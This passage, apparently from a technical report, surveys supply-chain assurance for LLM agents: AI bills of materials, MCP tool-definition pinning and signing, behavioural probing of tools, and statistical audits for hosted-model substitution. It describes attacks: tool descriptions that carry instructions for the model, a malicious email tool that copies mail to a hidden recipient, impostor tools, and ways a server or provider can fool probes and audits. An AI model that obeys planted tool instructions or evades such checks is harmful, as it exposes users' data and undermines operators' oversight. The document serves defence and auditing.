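| | SPDX, since version 3.0 | CycloneDX, since version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A special package type with fields for training, limitations and known risks | A model component with an attached model card |
| Dataset | A special package type with fields for size, collection and known bias | A data component |
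| Link from model to data | A "trained on" or "tested on" relationship | A reference in the model card |
| Link from a copy to its original | A "has variant" relationship | A "pedigree" field |

SPDX is better suited to tracing a dataset to every model trained on it, because it records the link as a relationship that software can follow in either direction. CycloneDX can list a remote service with its address, which suits a hosted model that the customer never downloads. But a fact recorded in either format is of little use if the customer's scanner ignores the field containing it, as the scanners did with CycloneDX's "pedigree" field.

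### An entry for the support assistant

Here is part of a list that the retailer could write for its assistant:

| Field | Hosted model | Filter's classifier | Gateway library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The provider | The account that published it | The LiteLLM project |
| Version | A dated model name | A commit in the public repository | 1.82.6 |
| Hash | Unknown | Hash of the weights file | Hash of the package |
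| Derived from | Unknown | Another model, if the publisher names one | Not applicable |
| Training data | Unknown, apart from what the provider has published | Whatever the model card states | Not applicable |
| Components behind it | Unknown | Listed in its configuration files | Full list from the lockfile |

The retailer writes "unknown" because both sets of guidance call for marking such gaps. CISA also asks authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The provider knows the hosted model's hash but the retailer doesn't, so only a list from the provider could fill that gap.

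The dated model name is not equivalent to the library's version number, because it doesn't cover the provider's safety classifiers, routing or serving software.

### Signed links from data to weights

Anyone can claim in a bill of materials that a model was trained on a particular dataset. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Trusted AI Bill of Materials in which the responsible party signs each such claim.

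The developer hashes each training dataset and signs a record of the hash, the source and the licence. The training code has its own signed record, with an SBOM attached. After training, the record for the weights links to the data and code that produced them, and the record for the finished system links to the weights, the settings and the code that runs the model. An auditor can follow these links back to the data and check each hash. The developer can also follow them forward, for instance to find every model trained with a library that turns out to have a flaw.

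TAIBOM's evaluation is a qualitative comparison with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks. It includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how many errors the links would catch or how much work they take. SPDX can express a dataset's role in training through its "trained on" relationship, although this doesn't prove that the claim is true. The evaluation's criticism that SPDX has no way to express that role is therefore too harsh.

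TAIBOM still relies on the word of whoever trained the model for the link from data to weights, because retraining can't confirm it. Its hashes can show whether a dataset was altered after signing, but not whether it was already poisoned by then. Safronov and colleagues accept that "trusted" does not mean secure, and that the scheme assumes honest data suppliers and a sound signing system.

If a signed dataset later proves harmful, someone has to withdraw the signatures on everything derived from it, and TAIBOM does not yet have a procedure for this. For very large datasets, the paper suggests hashing only a sample of the data, which would detect the loss of half a dataset but would probably miss a few well-chosen insertions. If the sample is a random tenth of the blocks and an attacker alters five blocks without knowing which are in it, the chance that the sample contains none of the five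 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

### What a tool can do

An SBOM entry for the retailer's own MCP server gives its package and version, but not the fact that one of its tools can pay out money. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, describe a Semantic MCP-BOM that records this kind of information. For the refund tool, it would include:

- the description that the model reads and the inputs that the tool accepts
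- which inputs are risky, such as the amount and the recipient
- whether the tool reads protected data or performs a sensitive action
- whether the server checks the inputs and logs each call.

A program then searches the entries for four mistakes: a description that contains instructions for the model, a risky input with no restrictions, a missing log, and a server that doesn't check its inputs. The official MCP registry couldn't supply these entries because it doesn't store tool definitions. The retailer could write most of them for its own server, but it can't see whether the courier's server checks its inputs.

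The evaluation used three servers, each in a weak and a repaired version. Checking these six versions for four possible mistakes gave 24 cases, half of which contained a real mistake. The program found all 12 real mistakes but also flagged 9 of the 12 cases without one. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was therefore 12/21, or 0.571. Its F1 score was 0.727 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flagging all 24 cases without checking them would have scored 0.667, so the result is weak evidence that the list helps to tell good servers from bad ones.

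Hao and Tan also calculate a residual risk for each server:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage).

Exposure is a weighted count of the sensitive things a server can do, and control coverage is the share of these protected by measures such as logging and input checks. After the repairs, average residual risk fell from 15.31 to 6.09 and the number of warnings fell from 27 to 16. The repairs were bound to lower residual risk somewhat because they added controls that the formula counts, using weights the researchers chose by hand.

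Attacks on the running servers gave less clear results. For the document server, the residual risk score fell from 15.75 to 5.40, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.3% to 25%. That test had only 36 runs, so the increase may be due to chance, but it is still a good reason not to approve a server based on its score.

Some dangers don't appear in a bill of materials. For example, it can show that one tool reads confidential email and another sends messages, but only a record of an actual run can show that text from an email ended up in a message.

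### A list made from source code

People forget to update bills of materials they write by hand. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) generates one from an agent's source code. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that supplies ready-made parts such as "agent", "tool" and "memory". Ordinary analysis software treats a line that gives an agent a tool like any other function call. AgentFlow can interpret 143 such constructs across five frameworks.

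AgentFlow first finds every agent, prompt, model, tool, memory store and approval rule in the code. It then connects them in a graph, with separate links for what belongs to an agent, what the agent can call and where information can flow. The bill of materials lists each agent and everything attached to it. For the retailer's assistant, AgentFlow could show that the agent using the refund tool also reads messages from customers, which a flat list of components would not show.

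Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and three existing tools on 100 projects:

| Tool | Projects analysed | Components found | Relationships found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 2,295 | 1,008 |
| Drako | 100 | 971 | 107 |
| Cisco | 100 | 141 | 22 |
| Trusera | 100 | 3,615 | None |

Trusera found the most components, but its list was not necessarily better, because many of them were software packages and none were agents or prompts. Two of the researchers checked AgentFlow's lists against the source code, but the paper gives no error rate for those lists.

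Another part of the study suggests, indirectly, that the links AgentFlow reports are mostly real. AgentFlow flagged 238 of 5,399 projects because text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. The researchers checked 100 of its reports and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. In another 25, AgentFlow had traced the path correctly but misjudged the danger of the tool at the end, so the path was right in 98 of the 100 reports. This check doesn't measure how many links AgentFlow misses. Among 100 unflagged agents with sensitive tools, the researchers found nine risks.

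The program works only on Python code and can miss tools that an agent loads while running. It also examines only the developer's own code, so it would find the address of the courier's server but not the language model that the server uses. It would probably miss the retailer's account connection, because that connection is a permission in the customer-record system, not a line of code.

### What governments ask for

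Most official documents on AI-BOMs are advisory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) tells organisations to "require and maintain" an AI-BOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documentation. It updated this guidance in March 2026, and agencies from seven other countries have endorsed it. The G7's minimum elements are also voluntary. The French agency ANSSI expects them to change as the technology does, according to its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in its summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), that following them could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

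Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. This documentation includes the model's architecture, its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The article does not require a hash of the weights, and it allows providers to protect trade secrets. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

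The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM, which must cover at least the top-level dependencies. A manufacturer could meet that minimum without listing LiteLLM if the product included it only as a dependency of another package.

| Document | Binding? | On whom | From when |
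|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guidance | No | Organisations that develop or use AI | Published October 2025, updated March 2026 |
| G7 minimum elements for AI | No | Developers and users of AI systems | Published May 2026 |
| CISA's minimum elements for software | No | Organisations that make, buy or run software | Published July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Yes | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
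| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | 11 December 2027 for the SBOM duty |

The dates for the two laws are those in the texts as adopted. The retailer would probably benefit from Article 53, because it builds its assistant on somebody else's model. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't require the retailer to write an SBOM, since it doesn't sell the chat assistant on its website as a product.

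### When the list goes out of date

CISA asks for a new SBOM with every release or update. The retailer can automate this for its own code; AgentFlow, for example, took a median of 14 seconds per project. But when the provider changes the hosted model, the retailer has no release of its own to prompt a new SBOM.

At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured, 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has about a 58% chance of at least one detectable change within a year (1 − e^(−0.86)). A list that the retailer makes once a year is therefore more likely than not to be out of date before the next one. It would still look correct, because it contains only the model's name. The G7 elements include the date of the system's latest update, and a model update counts as one, but the retailer can fill in that date only if the provider announces the change.

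An up-to-date list would not have revealed the retailer's broken filter either. In these lists, a dependency means that one component includes another, needs it to run or derives from it. The G7 elements have no place to record that a filter looks for an apology in the model's refusals. The retailer could add a note, but no scanner would act on it.

### What suppliers are willing to disclose

A list contains only what the supplier chooses to share. Suppliers can often fill in the G7 elements with a link to existing documentation, such as a model card, and Safronov and colleagues point out that model cards are self-reported. CISA lets buyers treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential information. A large customer may be able to insist on a fuller list, but a small retailer probably has to accept the one it receives.

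Suppliers also have good reasons for secrecy. A model's training data and methods can be valuable to competitors, and an attacker could use a list of exact package versions to look up known flaws. CISA therefore allows suppliers to restrict who receives an SBOM. The retailer also has reason to keep its filter rules secret, because publishing them would show customers who wanted fraudulent refunds what to avoid.

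Some of the most useful information would reveal very little. The retailer would know when to retest if the provider shared either a hash of the model's weights or a version number that changes whenever the provider alters the model, its system prompt or its safety classifiers. Neither would disclose the weights. The version number would be more useful, because it covers more of the system and because a provider that runs differently compressed copies of a model would have several hashes.

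The G7 document names no hosted-model provider that publishes a list of this kind. The retailer could ask for the version number in its contract, in line with the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice to include security requirements there. It would still have to trust the provider, since it can't confirm from a document which model is answering.

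## Fixing tool definitions and testing tool behaviour

A bill of materials can record a tool's description, but the tool's operator can change that description later. Definition pinning lets the client detect the change. When the retailer approves the courier's tracking tool, the client stores a hash of the tool's name, description and input format. It recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the tool list. If the courier has added "include the customer's full message" to the description, the hashes differ, and the client withholds the tool until somebody approves the new text.

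This requires almost no resources and no cooperation from the courier. The client should keep the old text as well as the hash, so that a person can see what changed. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, can already make such a comparison by hashing each tool's description, input format and title.

It is safer to hash the whole tool definition than only some of its fields. A definition can also include annotations, which are optional labels that can, for example, mark a tool as read-only. Suppose an application asks for confirmation only when a tool lacks that label. A server could add the label to a refund tool, and the application would stop asking for confirmation even though a hash of the tool's name, description and input format stayed the same.

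### What the protocol and its clients do

Since MCP doesn't require proof that a tool's content is intact, Shen and colleagues advise clients to store hashes of approved definitions and alert users to changes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, lists seven possible fields for a definition, none of which is a version number, a hash or a signature. A client can detect a change by computing its own hash, but the definition doesn't show whether the change was a planned release.

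In this version, servers send change notices only to clients that have opened a channel for them. Servers also state how long a client may reuse a tool list, but Model Context Protocol calls this period an estimate because the list can change sooner. The official Python library reuses lists by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, it discards a stored list when a change notice arrives, but only if the developer has opened the channel. The list can also depend on an account's permissions, so a client should keep separate hashes for each account.

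There is little public evidence that the main clients ask for approval again when a description changes. The Cursor forum thread *MCP* also cites a report of Claude Code ignoring change notices. One contributor blames the specification, which implies that clients should fetch the list again but doesn't state it explicitly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support for the new version was rolling out across Claude products. Supporting the new version doesn't entail pinning definitions, because the specification doesn't call for it.

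*Same Name, Different Server* recommends that the registry store a version of every tool definition, publish the differences in machine-readable form, and require new consent when a server moves to another host.

### Signed definitions

A stored hash can show that a definition has changed, but not who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The tool's provider gives each definition a version number, lists the permissions that the tool needs, and signs the result with a private key. The client then makes these checks:

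1. It verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the tool is new, or its version is newer than the approved one, the client asks the user for approval.
3. If the version is the same, the client compares the definition with the stored hash. A mismatch means that somebody changed the definition without changing the version, so the client logs tampering and asks again.
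4. If the version is older than the approved one, the client allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on local policy.

The third step is too lenient, because a hurried user can approve a definition that the client has logged as tampered with. Blocking the definition would be safer, since an honest provider can always issue a new version number.

Signatures make it harder to impersonate a provider, but only if the client knows which key to expect. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the package with their own key. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a registry that would hold providers' public keys, signed definitions and a log of changes.

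ETDI is weaker against a provider who turns malicious, or an intruder on the provider's server. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server code so that the tool also uploads the user's financial documents. The provider still calls it version 1.0, so the signed definition stays the same and every check passes. They suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests its backend accepts and the responses it returns. But a tool can start copying files without changing that contract. *Systematization of Knowledge* therefore goes too far when it says that version tags prevent such attacks by requiring a new signature for any functional change, because the client can't tell whether a provider has followed that rule.

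### Comparing what tools do

Chen and colleagues tested definition hashes against impostor tools that copied a tool's definition exactly but returned different answers. With five candidates, a client that relied on the hash picked the right tool 20% of the time, no better than guessing. The test's design guaranteed this result, but real attackers can copy definitions just as easily.

Somebody therefore has to examine what the tool does. *MCPShield* (2026) has a language model compare a tool's behaviour over repeated calls and score the change from 1 to 5. The instructions tell the model to treat change alone as harmless and to reserve high scores for behaviour that contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects. This should avoid many false alarms over ordinary updates, but it relies on the model's judgment.

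ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, compares the tool with a fixed record instead. When the user first admits a trusted tool, ProbeID generates test inputs, or probes, from the tool's input format. These include extreme values, permitted options, and requests with and without the optional fields. It stores the tool's responses as the reference. To check the tool later, it secretly picks a random subset of these probes and sends them to whatever now answers under the tool's name. If there are several candidates, each gets the same probes.

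Some differences are harmless, so ProbeID first removes twelve kinds of field that tend to change with every call, such as timestamps and request identifiers. It then measures the distance between the new response and the stored one on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response has four fields and one has a different value, the difference in output is 1/4. ProbeID also compares the status code and any change in the tool's stored data. If the three differences are *a*, *b* and *c*, the distance is

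1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

A tool's score is its average distance from the reference over all the probes. ProbeID picks the candidate with the lowest score, but picks none if that score is too high or if the two lowest scores are too close together. The retailer would normally have one candidate, the server at the courier's address, so only the first condition would apply. If ProbeID picks none, the application can ask a person.

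The list of removed fields needs care because it includes any field named "date" or "id". If the courier's tool returned delivery dates in a field called "date", they could all become wrong without affecting the score. In one experiment, ProbeID identified 95.2% of tools correctly with field removal on and 97.4% with it off, because some impostors had changed only the removed fields.

### How many probes it takes

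Suppose the trusted tool is among the candidates and ProbeID always picks the nearest one. If it draws the probes at random and the responses to different probes are independent, it picks a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ when

*m* > (2/γ²) · ln(2(*n* + *k*)/δ).

Here *m* is the number of probes, *n* is the number of tools in the original pool, *k* is the number of impostors added, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a wrong choice. The margin γ is the smallest gap between the trusted tool's expected distance from the reference and that of any wrong tool. The logarithm is natural.

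The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For one candidate, the probability that the average strays by γ/2 or more is at most 2e^(−*m*γ²/2). If no candidate's average strays that far, the right tool is nearest. Adding up the probabilities for all *n* + *k* candidates and requiring the total to be below δ gives the formula.

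With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, 2/γ² is 8. For 10 candidates, ln(20/0.05) is about 5.99, so *m* must exceed 47.9 and ProbeID needs 48 probes. For 100 candidates, the logarithm is about 8.29 and ProbeID needs 67 probes. Ten times as many candidates require only 19 more probes, but each candidate has to answer every probe, so the total number of calls rises from 480 to 6,700.

The margin has a much larger effect. At γ = 0.1, even 10 candidates require 1,199 probes. Nobody knows the margin beforehand, because it depends on how the impostor behaves.

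The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when ProbeID can refuse to decide, because it then limits the probability that a check ends in a wrong decision rather than the share of decisions that are wrong. If ProbeID decided only one check in ten, a 5% limit would still allow half of those decisions to be wrong.

### Eleven weeks with 59 tools

To see how real tools change, Chen and colleagues recorded responses from 59 tools on 16 published servers and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation, although the servers' versions were pinned. The researchers found no evidence that any of these changes were malicious.

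Three were weather tools, whose answers are supposed to change. A fourth recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance from the reference rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server didn't change. The researchers attribute the rise to the online service the tool queries.

The other three changed when the researchers had to reinstall their servers. They installed the same server versions as before, but the servers' shared toolkit accepted a range of versions of a validation library, and the format of the error messages changed. A lockfile that covered transitive dependencies would probably have prevented this.

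The study shows that a server's version number does not reliably indicate what its tools will return. Seven in 59 is not an estimate of how often tools become dangerous, because the researchers chose reputable servers that needed no login. Also, 18 of the 59 tools returned an error to every initial probe, so the researchers saw little of those tools' normal behaviour.

The researchers also checked whether a simple test would have caught the changes. The test used up to 32 probes and treated any difference as a mismatch. It would have refused three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it would have accepted had only one recorded probe, which is too little evidence for the test ever to refuse a tool.

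### Wrong answers in an agent's tasks

In another experiment, an AI agent worked on 16 tasks using tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. Chen and colleagues replaced the servers with altered ones that had identical tool definitions. They then repeated the agent's calls on the original servers to find which answers were wrong.

| Check before use | Probe calls | Wrong answers received | Tasks affected | Calls refused |
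|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| ProbeID's distance, up to 32 probes | 8,398 | 35 | 13 of 16 | 31 |
| ProbeID's distance, up to 512 probes | 126,428 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 |
| Exact comparison, up to 32 probes | 8,412 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 |

With up to 512 probes, ProbeID cut the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9, and two repetitions gave the same counts. It never refused an unaltered tool. The benchmark recorded every task as a success with or without the altered servers, so a developer who watched only the completion rate would not have noticed the alterations.

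Exact comparison did about as well with a fifteenth of the probe calls. It counts a response as wrong if any field differs, whereas ProbeID's distance gives partial credit. When a faulty unit conversion changed one field out of several, the margin was 0.13 to 0.18 for ProbeID and 0.65 to 0.88 for exact comparison. The required number of probes falls with the square of the margin, so a margin four or five times as large needs roughly 16 to 25 times fewer probes. One fewer task was affected with exact comparison, but a difference that small in a single run doesn't show that it protects better.

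The two methods also tied at 95.2% in the experiment on removed fields. That test was too easy to separate them, because a method that used only the type and length of each response scored 92.7%. Exact comparison fails badly when responses contain random values that the cleaning step doesn't remove. Adding ten such fields cut its accuracy to 8.3%, while ProbeID's distance measure stayed at 95.0%. For a tool that gives consistent answers, the retailer could start with exact comparison and a short list of fields to ignore.

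### What defeats the tests

If the tool was already malicious when the user admitted it, the reference contains the malicious responses and ProbeID accepts them from then on.

The probes can also miss the behaviour that changed. In the agent experiment, all the wrong answers that got past the full set of probes came from two tools, and sending the same probes more often would not have helped. One tool calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent stored earlier. The probes named matrices that didn't exist, so the original and altered versions returned the same error. The other tool converts several units at once, and ProbeID had generated only seven distinct probes for it, none of which involved an altered conversion.

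Rare changes are hard to catch for a similar reason. An impostor that gives the original answers on a share ρ of inputs passes *m* independent probes with probability ρ^*m*. With ρ = 0.99 and 32 probes, this is about 72%. An impostor that recognises the probes can pass more often. The courier's server receives every probe the retailer sends, so after enough checks its operator could learn them all and answer them with the old code.

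A tool can steal data without changing its responses. The malicious version of postmark-mcp sent the requested email and added a hidden recipient, so its reply could have been the same as before. MCPShield checks for side effects such as new network addresses and file access, which ProbeID doesn't detect. But the hidden copy probably went through Postmark's normal service, in which case MCPShield would have found no new network address.

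Some tools are also unsafe to probe. The retailer can't test its refund tool on the live system without paying out money. Chen and colleagues had trouble testing even a harmless counter, because each probe raised the count and the original tool no longer matched its own reference. They fixed this by restarting the counter from a clean state before each set of probes. The retailer can do the same with its own server, but the courier would have to provide a test environment for the courier's server.

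### The burden of checking

Checking a hash requires no extra tool calls, whereas probing can require more calls than the work itself. In one agent run with exact comparison and unaltered servers, 8,846 of the 10,300 tool calls were probes. Recording the reference responses for the four servers beforehand took another 76,174 calls.

How long a check takes depends on the server. A check with 512 probes took less than a second on a local machine, but 96 probes to a public weather service took about four minutes. A version of ProbeID that stops once the evidence is clear rejected thoroughly altered local tools after 8 probes on average, but needed 128 to accept an unchanged one. Most checks will involve unchanged tools, so 128 is the better guide to how many probes a check will need. The retailer could probe the courier's server once a day, perhaps with the tracking numbers of parcels delivered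 long ago, whose records should no longer change. A changed tool could still do harm for up to a day before the next check.

Approving updates takes people's attention, which is scarcer than computing time. ETDI requires approval for every new version, even one that corrects a spelling mistake, and behavioural tests add further requests. In a further study of 38 tools, ProbeID rejected all 16 whose answers changed because of reworded error messages. Its original rule also missed some harmful changes, accepting 14 of 22 local tools that gave wrong answers on about one input in twenty. A stricter rule, which the researchers added after seeing these results, caught all 14 but rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer.

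Approving small edits automatically would reduce requests, but a small edit can change what an agent does, as the train-ticket experiment showed. With only two MCP servers, the retailer can probably review every change. If the tracking tool changes at night, the assistant can send customers to the courier's website until the morning. The team then has to decide whether to trust the new version before recording its responses as the new reference. If the team can't inspect the server, it may have to ask the courier what changed.

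## Proving which model is being served

The retailer can compare a hosted model's answers with earlier ones, just as it can for a tool. But if the provider was already serving a cheaper model on the first day, the earlier answers came from that model too, and the comparison will not reveal the substitution.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, use the term "model substitution" for when a provider advertises and bills for one model but serves another. The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a quantized or fine-tuned copy, or a different developer's model. The usual motive is money, since a model with 70 billion parameters costs far less to run than one with 405 billion, but a provider might also switch models because the advertised one is busy. If the provider sends a tenth of the retailer's requests to a weaker model, the retailer's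 penetration testers may hardly have tested the model that some customers reach.

For a prompt *x*, let *P*_spec(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives the answer *y*, and let *P*_actual(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the endpoint gives it. The auditor must decide from samples whether the two are equal for every relevant prompt. If the provider diverts a share ρ of requests to another model, whose probabilities are *P*_alt, then

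*P*_actual = (1 − ρ) · *P*_spec + ρ · *P*_alt.

The smaller ρ is, the harder the substitution is to detect, although it also saves the provider less money.

### Six checks from outside

Cai and colleagues examined six kinds of check, mostly against 8-bit copies, which store each weight in 8 bits instead of the usual 16.

| Check | What they tried it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise a model's style | 8-bit copies of four models | 49% to 52% correct, no better than guessing |
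| Asking the model what it is | 8-bit copies, and models with a system prompt telling them to say they were Llama | Models named their family but rarely their size or precision, and the system prompt usually misled the check |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of answers | 8-bit copies mixed with the original | No better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the copy |
| Benchmark scores | 8-bit copies of five models | Scores generally close to the original's |
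| Comparing answers word for word, with random sampling switched off | Commercial services and a local copy | Answers never matched exactly on 100 prompts |
| Comparing log probabilities | The same model on different hardware and software | Small differences even without a substitution |

They consider log probabilities the strongest of these signals, but their experiment measured how much log probabilities vary between set-ups that run the claimed model. It did not measure how often the check detects a different model.

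An 8-bit copy of a model is close to the hardest substitute to detect. A cruder swap is fairly easy to notice if the provider does nothing to hide it. In earlier work, a style classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time.

A provider that wants to hide a model substitution can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. It can stop returning log probabilities. It can also keep its temperature setting secret, so that a customer can't tell whether a low benchmark score comes from the setting or from another model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably exposes "a determined adversary".

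### Comparing samples with a trusted copy

Two statistical tests do better than most of these checks, but both require the auditor to have a trusted copy of the model. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can download the weights and run them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both the endpoint and the trusted copy. Let *k*(*a*, *b*) be the number of positions at which answers *a* and *b* have the same token. If *X* and *X*′ are random answers from the copy and *Y* and *Y*′ are random answers from the endpoint, the test estimates

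E *k*(*X*, *X*′) + E *k*(*Y*, *Y*′) − 2 · E *k*(*X*, *Y*),

where E means the average. The result is near zero if both sets come from the same model.

Suppose the trusted copy returns "your parcel is late" and "your parcel is here", and the endpoint returns "the parcel is late" and "the parcel is here". Counting each word as a token, the two answers within each set agree in three positions. Answers from different sets agree in 2.5 positions on average, so the estimate is 3 + 3 − (2 × 2.5) = 1. The auditor judges whether that is large by repeating the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the trusted copy.

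With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Power drops when the endpoint returns only text, because the auditor must compare characters instead of tokens. For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the character-based test always detected a 4-bit copy but detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more than its 5% false-alarm rate.

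In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the 11 endpoints were serving other models. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the real Llama 3 as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also unusually alike, which a sampling setting could explain. Passing proves even less, since the test would have missed most 8-bit copies. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The results are more than two years old and are weak evidence of what these companies serve today.

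### One answer per prompt

A provider might notice an auditor who sends the same odd prompt ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending the endpoint 100 ordinary user prompts once each. The auditor also runs a trusted copy of the model locally, which answers each prompt 100 times, so the test needs 10,000 local answers but only 100 paid ones.

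The copy then scores every answer. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. A token ranked first adds log 1 = 0 to the total, and a token ranked tenth adds about 2.3. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 70 of the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt, its relative rank is 0.7.

If the endpoint runs the same model, these ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. With *n* prompts and the ranks sorted as *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂ ≤ … ≤ *r*ₙ, the test measures unevenness by

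ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)².

For four prompts, evenly spread ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of about 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61, because the endpoint keeps producing words to which the copy assigns low probability.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests while varying the share of requests that went to the substitute from none to all. The table gives the range of average power across the models they tried:

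| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| 8-bit copy | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Same model with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Neither test is much use against 8-bit copies, since their scores are close to the 0.05 that a test would get by raising alarms at random 5% of the time. Both are good at detecting a hidden system prompt that tells the model to ignore its restrictions, which would concern the retailer more than a small loss of precision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Model Equality Testing, which had only 100 answers from the endpoint instead of the 250 that Gao and colleagues used.

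The rank-based test is less sensitive to trivial differences. A Hugging Face endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored the space. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test on a provider that knew how it worked and could choose which prompts to divert.

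### Honest differences between providers

Both tests assume that an honest endpoint behaves like the auditor's copy. In practice, providers choose their own sampling settings, discourage repeated words, or add a default system prompt. Auditors who ignore these differences may accuse honest providers, but allowing for the differences makes the tests less sensitive.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much sensitivity the tests lose because of this. They raised each test's alarm threshold until 16 to 18 legitimate configurations rarely set it off, then simulated a provider that sent 10% of its requests to a cheaper relative of the advertised model or to its previous release. With 200 requests, neither test detected the substitution. This version of Model Equality Testing used only two answers per prompt, but a separate check with ten answers per prompt also missed the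 substitution, even when the provider diverted 25% of requests.

API-TAIL distinguishes a provider's settings, which tend to shift all the answers slightly, from a substitute model, which produces a few answers that are very unlikely under the advertised model. The auditor first uses a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate each answer's surprisal, which is higher for less likely answers. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the batch's overall surprisal is no higher than that of the copy's own answers would be. Finally, the auditor counts the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations above the value expected for the copy's answers. The method flags a possible substitution if more than about five to eight of 200 answers exceed that threshold, with the exact limit depending on the model and the request settings.

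TokenRhythm's auditing method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It required less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes on a graphics card. However, it almost never detected the previous release of a Qwen model in long answers from the developer's own platform. It also flagged one provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. The researchers work for TokenRhythm, so independent tests would be useful.

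*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also tries to distinguish substitution from legitimate changes. Its audit estimates the share of answers that come from another model. The estimate was 4% when a provider had only changed the temperature slightly, and 53% when another model generated every answer. The second estimate was far below the true figure of 100%, but easy to distinguish from the first.

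*AgentProv* (2026) also argues that system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. It instead compares which tools a model calls in prepared situations, and it distinguished the two model versions in all 630 pairs tested. This method might suit the retailer's assistant, which already calls tools, but the auditor still needs a trusted reference.

### When nobody outside has the weights

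The retailer's provider has never published the weights of its chat model, so the retailer can't run a trusted copy.

A test could use another endpoint as the reference. *KBF* (2026), for example, records a model's fingerprint from one chosen provider on OpenRouter, with automatic switching between providers turned off. A customer who bought the model through a reseller could compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's service. The comparison might expose a dishonest reseller, but it assumes that the developer is serving the right model.

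If the retailer buys directly from the developer, it has no independent way to know which weights the model's name should refer to, so it can only check that the name keeps referring to the same weights.

### Why detecting a change is easier

Log probability tracking is a cheap and sensitive way to check whether an endpoint has changed. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' pessimism about software methods, because detecting a change is an easier task. The auditor compares the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, so unusual settings that stay the same affect both samples and mostly cancel out. Also, providers that update their servers without announcing it are usually not trying to fool anyone.

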